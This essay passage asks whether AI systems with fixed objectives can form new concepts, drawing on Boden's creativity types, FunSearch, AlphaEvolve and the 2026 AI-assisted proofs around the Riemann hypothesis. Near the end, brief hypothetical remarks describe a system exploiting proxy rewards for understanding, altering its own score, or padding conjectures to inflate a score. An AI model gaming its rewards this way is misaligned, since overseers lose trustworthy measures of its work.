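The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction in the 1990s. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries. In Boden's terms,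 the originality claim is that optimisers can combine and explore but not transform. She expected AI to have more trouble evaluating new ideas than generating them.

Whether a discovery counts as exploration or transformation depends on how you describe the space. Negative numbers lie outside the space of positive numbers but inside the space of definitions a mathematician could write down. Similarly, a program in an ordinary programming language can define functions that aren't built into the language. AlphaEvolve searches among such programs, so its concepts are less fixed than level 1 suggests. But unlike DreamCoder, it isn't designed to build a library of concepts that it carries from one problem to the next.

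Level 3 is a high standard for people too. Most scientists spend their careers using concepts that others invented and judging their results by standards they learned as students. A machine limited to level 2 could therefore be as original as most researchers, though not as original as the few who invented their field's concepts.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, the *abstraction barrier*, which holds that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because an agent with experience has to connect symbols to physical reality. On this view, a model might outperform people only through its speed and memory.

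Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

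A model trained only on books from Newton's time would probably fail to discover general relativity, but a brilliant person of that time would have failed too. Scientists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's laws to general relativity, and they had telescopes, laboratories and one another's results. The model could not measure the orbit of Mercury or the speed of light, so its failure would not show whether its training objective was at fault. A fairer comparison would give a large group of models instruments and let them test their ideas for as long as scientists did.

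Genewein and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that learning through interaction with the physical world might overcome the barrier, and that large groups of AI systems might surpass human organisations even if no single system got past it. But new concepts in physics or biology would still have to pass real experiments, and faster computing doesn't make chemical reactions run faster.

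Mathematics is a good place to test the originality claim because a computer can check a proof without the delay of a physical experiment, and because mathematicians have often solved hard problems by inventing new concepts.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve make discoveries

DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, combined a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of its problems was to find the largest possible *cap set*, a set of points in which no three form a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, points to choose from. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different.

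FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest anyone had found before contained 496. The number of ways to choose 512 points from 6,561 has 779 digits, so neither people nor computers could check them all.

FunSearch therefore searched for a program that would build a good set. People wrote the outer part, which considers the points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that gives each point its priority. Given some of the highest-scoring functions so far, it wrote a new one. The evaluator ran the resulting program and counted the points in the set. It rejected programs that failed and saved the rest for later attempts to build on. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs and periodically restarted the weakest, so that one early success would not take over the search.

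The language model's changes are much more likely to be useful than random edits, and the evaluator filters out its mistakes. Neither has to understand why a successful program works. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked with DeepMind on the problem, noticed symmetries in some of FunSearch's high-scoring programs and recognised that they could be useful. He used them to refine the problem he gave FunSearch, which then found better solutions.

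AlphaEvolve extended the method from single functions to whole programs. For matrix multiplication, it improved a program that searched for multiplication methods, and that program found the one with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the search as well as the answer, but people still chose the problem and wrote the test. Cao and Yang conclude that such systems can make real discoveries when designers give them a clear goal and a reliable evaluator.

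### Hundreds of theorems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription.

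Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. The number 6 is enough to refute the claim that every even number is the sum of two squares, for example, whereas proving a claim about infinitely many cases usually takes an argument that covers them all. The year's successes were not confined to obscure questions either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all.

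These figures show that AI can do more than refute conjectures, but they don't show how many of the proofs contain new concepts. Both general proofs and counterexamples can rely entirely on known methods or require a new idea.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Many mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. It concerns how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by less than 10⁵¹. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. He proposed that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line.

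OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that restricts the zeros to a narrower strip than mathematicians had previously proved. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but in this one they found hidden connections between old concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity of a very high order.

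On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed that the proof was correct.

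Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, lets readers separate some of his contributions from Claude's. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, with functions in place of whole numbers. The method counts solutions by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 50-fold zero at every solution, there are at most 20 solutions.

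Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simplified problem and guided the work towards a setting where they might apply to the full problem. The work then turned to *theta lifts*, an established method for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed linking them in a chain, where each lift would imitate one more repetition of a zero. Handling primes up to X took about √X lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

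The work also built on another AI result. Alpöge's timeline begins with an idea related to Stepanov's method in OpenAI's October release, and ends less than six weeks later. He chose the problem and the general direction, while Claude contributed technical work and at least one important idea. It is unclear from this history what Claude would have done without him, or whether he could have found the proof alone.

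### Did the proof need new concepts?

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and a family of bounds descended from Kenkichi Iwasawa's work as main components of the proof. Number theorists knew all of these before 2026. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics.

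Zador also used Claude to map how five computer-checked proofs draw on different fields. The Riemann proof had the widest range, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining two different fields. The comparison is rough, because the automatic analysis assigned steps to fields mainly by the names of files and results. Zador is not a mathematician, and five proofs are too few to establish a general difference between AI and people.

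In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Both Riemann results seem to fit the second description. They suggest that people overestimate how often a hard problem requires new concepts, because nobody can search every combination of the old ones. A system limited to existing concepts may therefore be able to do much more than the originality claim seems to imply.

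We cannot yet conclude that the full proof contains nothing conceptually new. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The 17 million lines might contain a new concept under a name that means nothing to a reader.

Logic offers no easy test either, because a proof never strictly needs a new definition. Anyone can replace a defined term with what it stands for, though the result may be impossibly long. Suppose a₁ means x times x, a₂ means a₁ times a₁, and so on. Writing out a₃₀ in full takes more than a billion copies of x. Some definitions are therefore indispensable in practice, and a system that searches for proofs has a strong reason to make them. A definition becomes an important concept when it helps with many other problems, and nobody has had time to find out whether any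 of Claude's definitions will.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers. He thinks mathematicians could use these ideas for all sorts of new things once they understood them. This is compatible with Quanta's report that the quasi-Riemann proof used two old concepts together in a way nobody had considered, because such a combination is a new idea even if it introduces no new concept.

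### Solving and understanding

A proof that nobody understands shows that a theorem is true, but does much less to help people think about other problems. Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. Newton's laws, for example, predict where the planets will be and also explain their movements by a single force. The Lean proof establishes that its theorem is true but doesn't give that kind of explanation.

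Tao argued in a summer 2026 lecture that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for what he calls proof digestion. McBurnett recounts that this includes explaining a proof, checking it and eventually finding the result's "right proof rather than its first proof". The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) similarly writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing new mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs.

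A particular objective could easily cause this imbalance. A proof checker accepts clumsy and elegant proofs alike, so a system rewarded only for passing the checker isn't rewarded for making its proofs clear. The problem also affects work written for people. In August, Alpöge used Claude to write a nearly 100-page paper answering an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was very poorly written.

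A fixed objective could reward more than correctness. Developers could still require a proof to be correct, but add points for shorter proofs, lemmas that help with other theorems, or explanations that let a reader solve a related problem. Each would be a proxy for understanding, and a system might learn to exploit it. For example, a very short proof may be harder to follow than a longer one. Understanding would still be hard to measure if the system could change its own score.

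### Who asks the questions?

People chose most of the problems that AI solved in 2026. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems. Alpöge used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, after another mathematician suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Mathematicians had known of the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years.

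There is at least one partial exception. In August, Anthropic described what happened when Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a different result about the zeta function, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It had recognised that a by-product of its work was worth reporting, which is part of what researchers do when they choose questions. The result was still closely related to the original request and extended mathematicians' existing ideas.

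Zeng (2026) argues in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* that a machine must do more than produce something new and useful to be creative. It must also notice what is wrong with a situation, decide which parts of it matter, act, observe the consequences and revise its view of the problem. A system that only solves problems from a list does little of this. But Zeng does not require the machine to choose its own ultimate purpose, and says people may assign its intentions. By this standard, a machine asked to reduce deaths from malaria could be creative if it discovered that the important question was about housing instead of drugs.

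Some of Zeng's ten requirements concern values and living well with people. They may be good requirements for a machine that people want to use, but they don't measure its ability to form concepts. A chemist who invents a weapon may be as inventive as one who finds a medicine.

An objective could also reward good questions. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", which is one sign that the hypothesis was a good question. A system could score a conjecture by how many other open questions it would settle. Because a system could inflate its score by joining 50 unrelated conjectures with "and", the score would also have to penalise length. This would resemble Cao and Yang's first condition, that a concept has to save more than it adds. Such a score would miss questions whose importance nobody can yet recognise, but research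 funding committees miss them too.

### Where the limits come from

Training data, as well as a fixed objective, may limit a model's originality. Cao and Yang cite several analyses which found that, unlike human researchers, language models produce research ideas that cover a narrow range and mostly combine existing ones. A model that has learned to predict text will tend to propose what usually comes next in similar texts, so someone who asks it for 1,000 ideas may get many versions of the same few. Sampling less likely answers or rewarding variety could help, and neither requires the model to change its own goals.

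Cao and Yang also mention a theorem about systems that retrain on their own output. If retraining never gives a positive probability to an output that had zero probability before, the system can never discover a valid result outside its original range. Taken literally, this barely restricts a language model, which gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, a model won't find a proof with a probability of one in 10³⁰ unless something guides the search towards it. Checkable intermediate steps can guide the search, and so can a person who suggests a promising approach, as Alpöge did.

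The lack of lasting memory is another cause. If a model invents a useful abstraction in one conversation and has nowhere to store it, the abstraction disappears when the conversation ends. Cao and Yang propose giving systems a store of concepts, testing which ones keep helping, and training the most useful into the model. DreamCoder already does something similar for small programs.

Human direction partly explains why AI systems have produced more answers than questions. A model that is given a list of problems and asked to solve them will mostly return solutions, so its output is poor evidence about whether it could have written a good list. To find out, researchers would have to collect questions from both AI systems and people, have both work on them without knowing who proposed which, and compare the results years later.

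The objective does matter when it gives no credit for a concept's future uses. The concept in the earlier example takes 200 symbols to define and saves 40 each time the system uses it. A system that is rewarded for short solutions and scored on one task at a time will never define the concept, because the definition makes its first solution longer. A system scored on its total solution length over 100 tasks will define it, although that objective is also fixed.

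Cao and Yang likewise suggest new training objectives that reward a system for forming useful concepts. They also want systems to revise their own tests, because no existing test can measure the full value of a concept with uses still to come. A large group of AI systems could preserve apparently useless ideas until somebody needed them, as communities of researchers do. Each system could have a fixed objective, as long as the objectives differed and the systems could use one another's discoveries.
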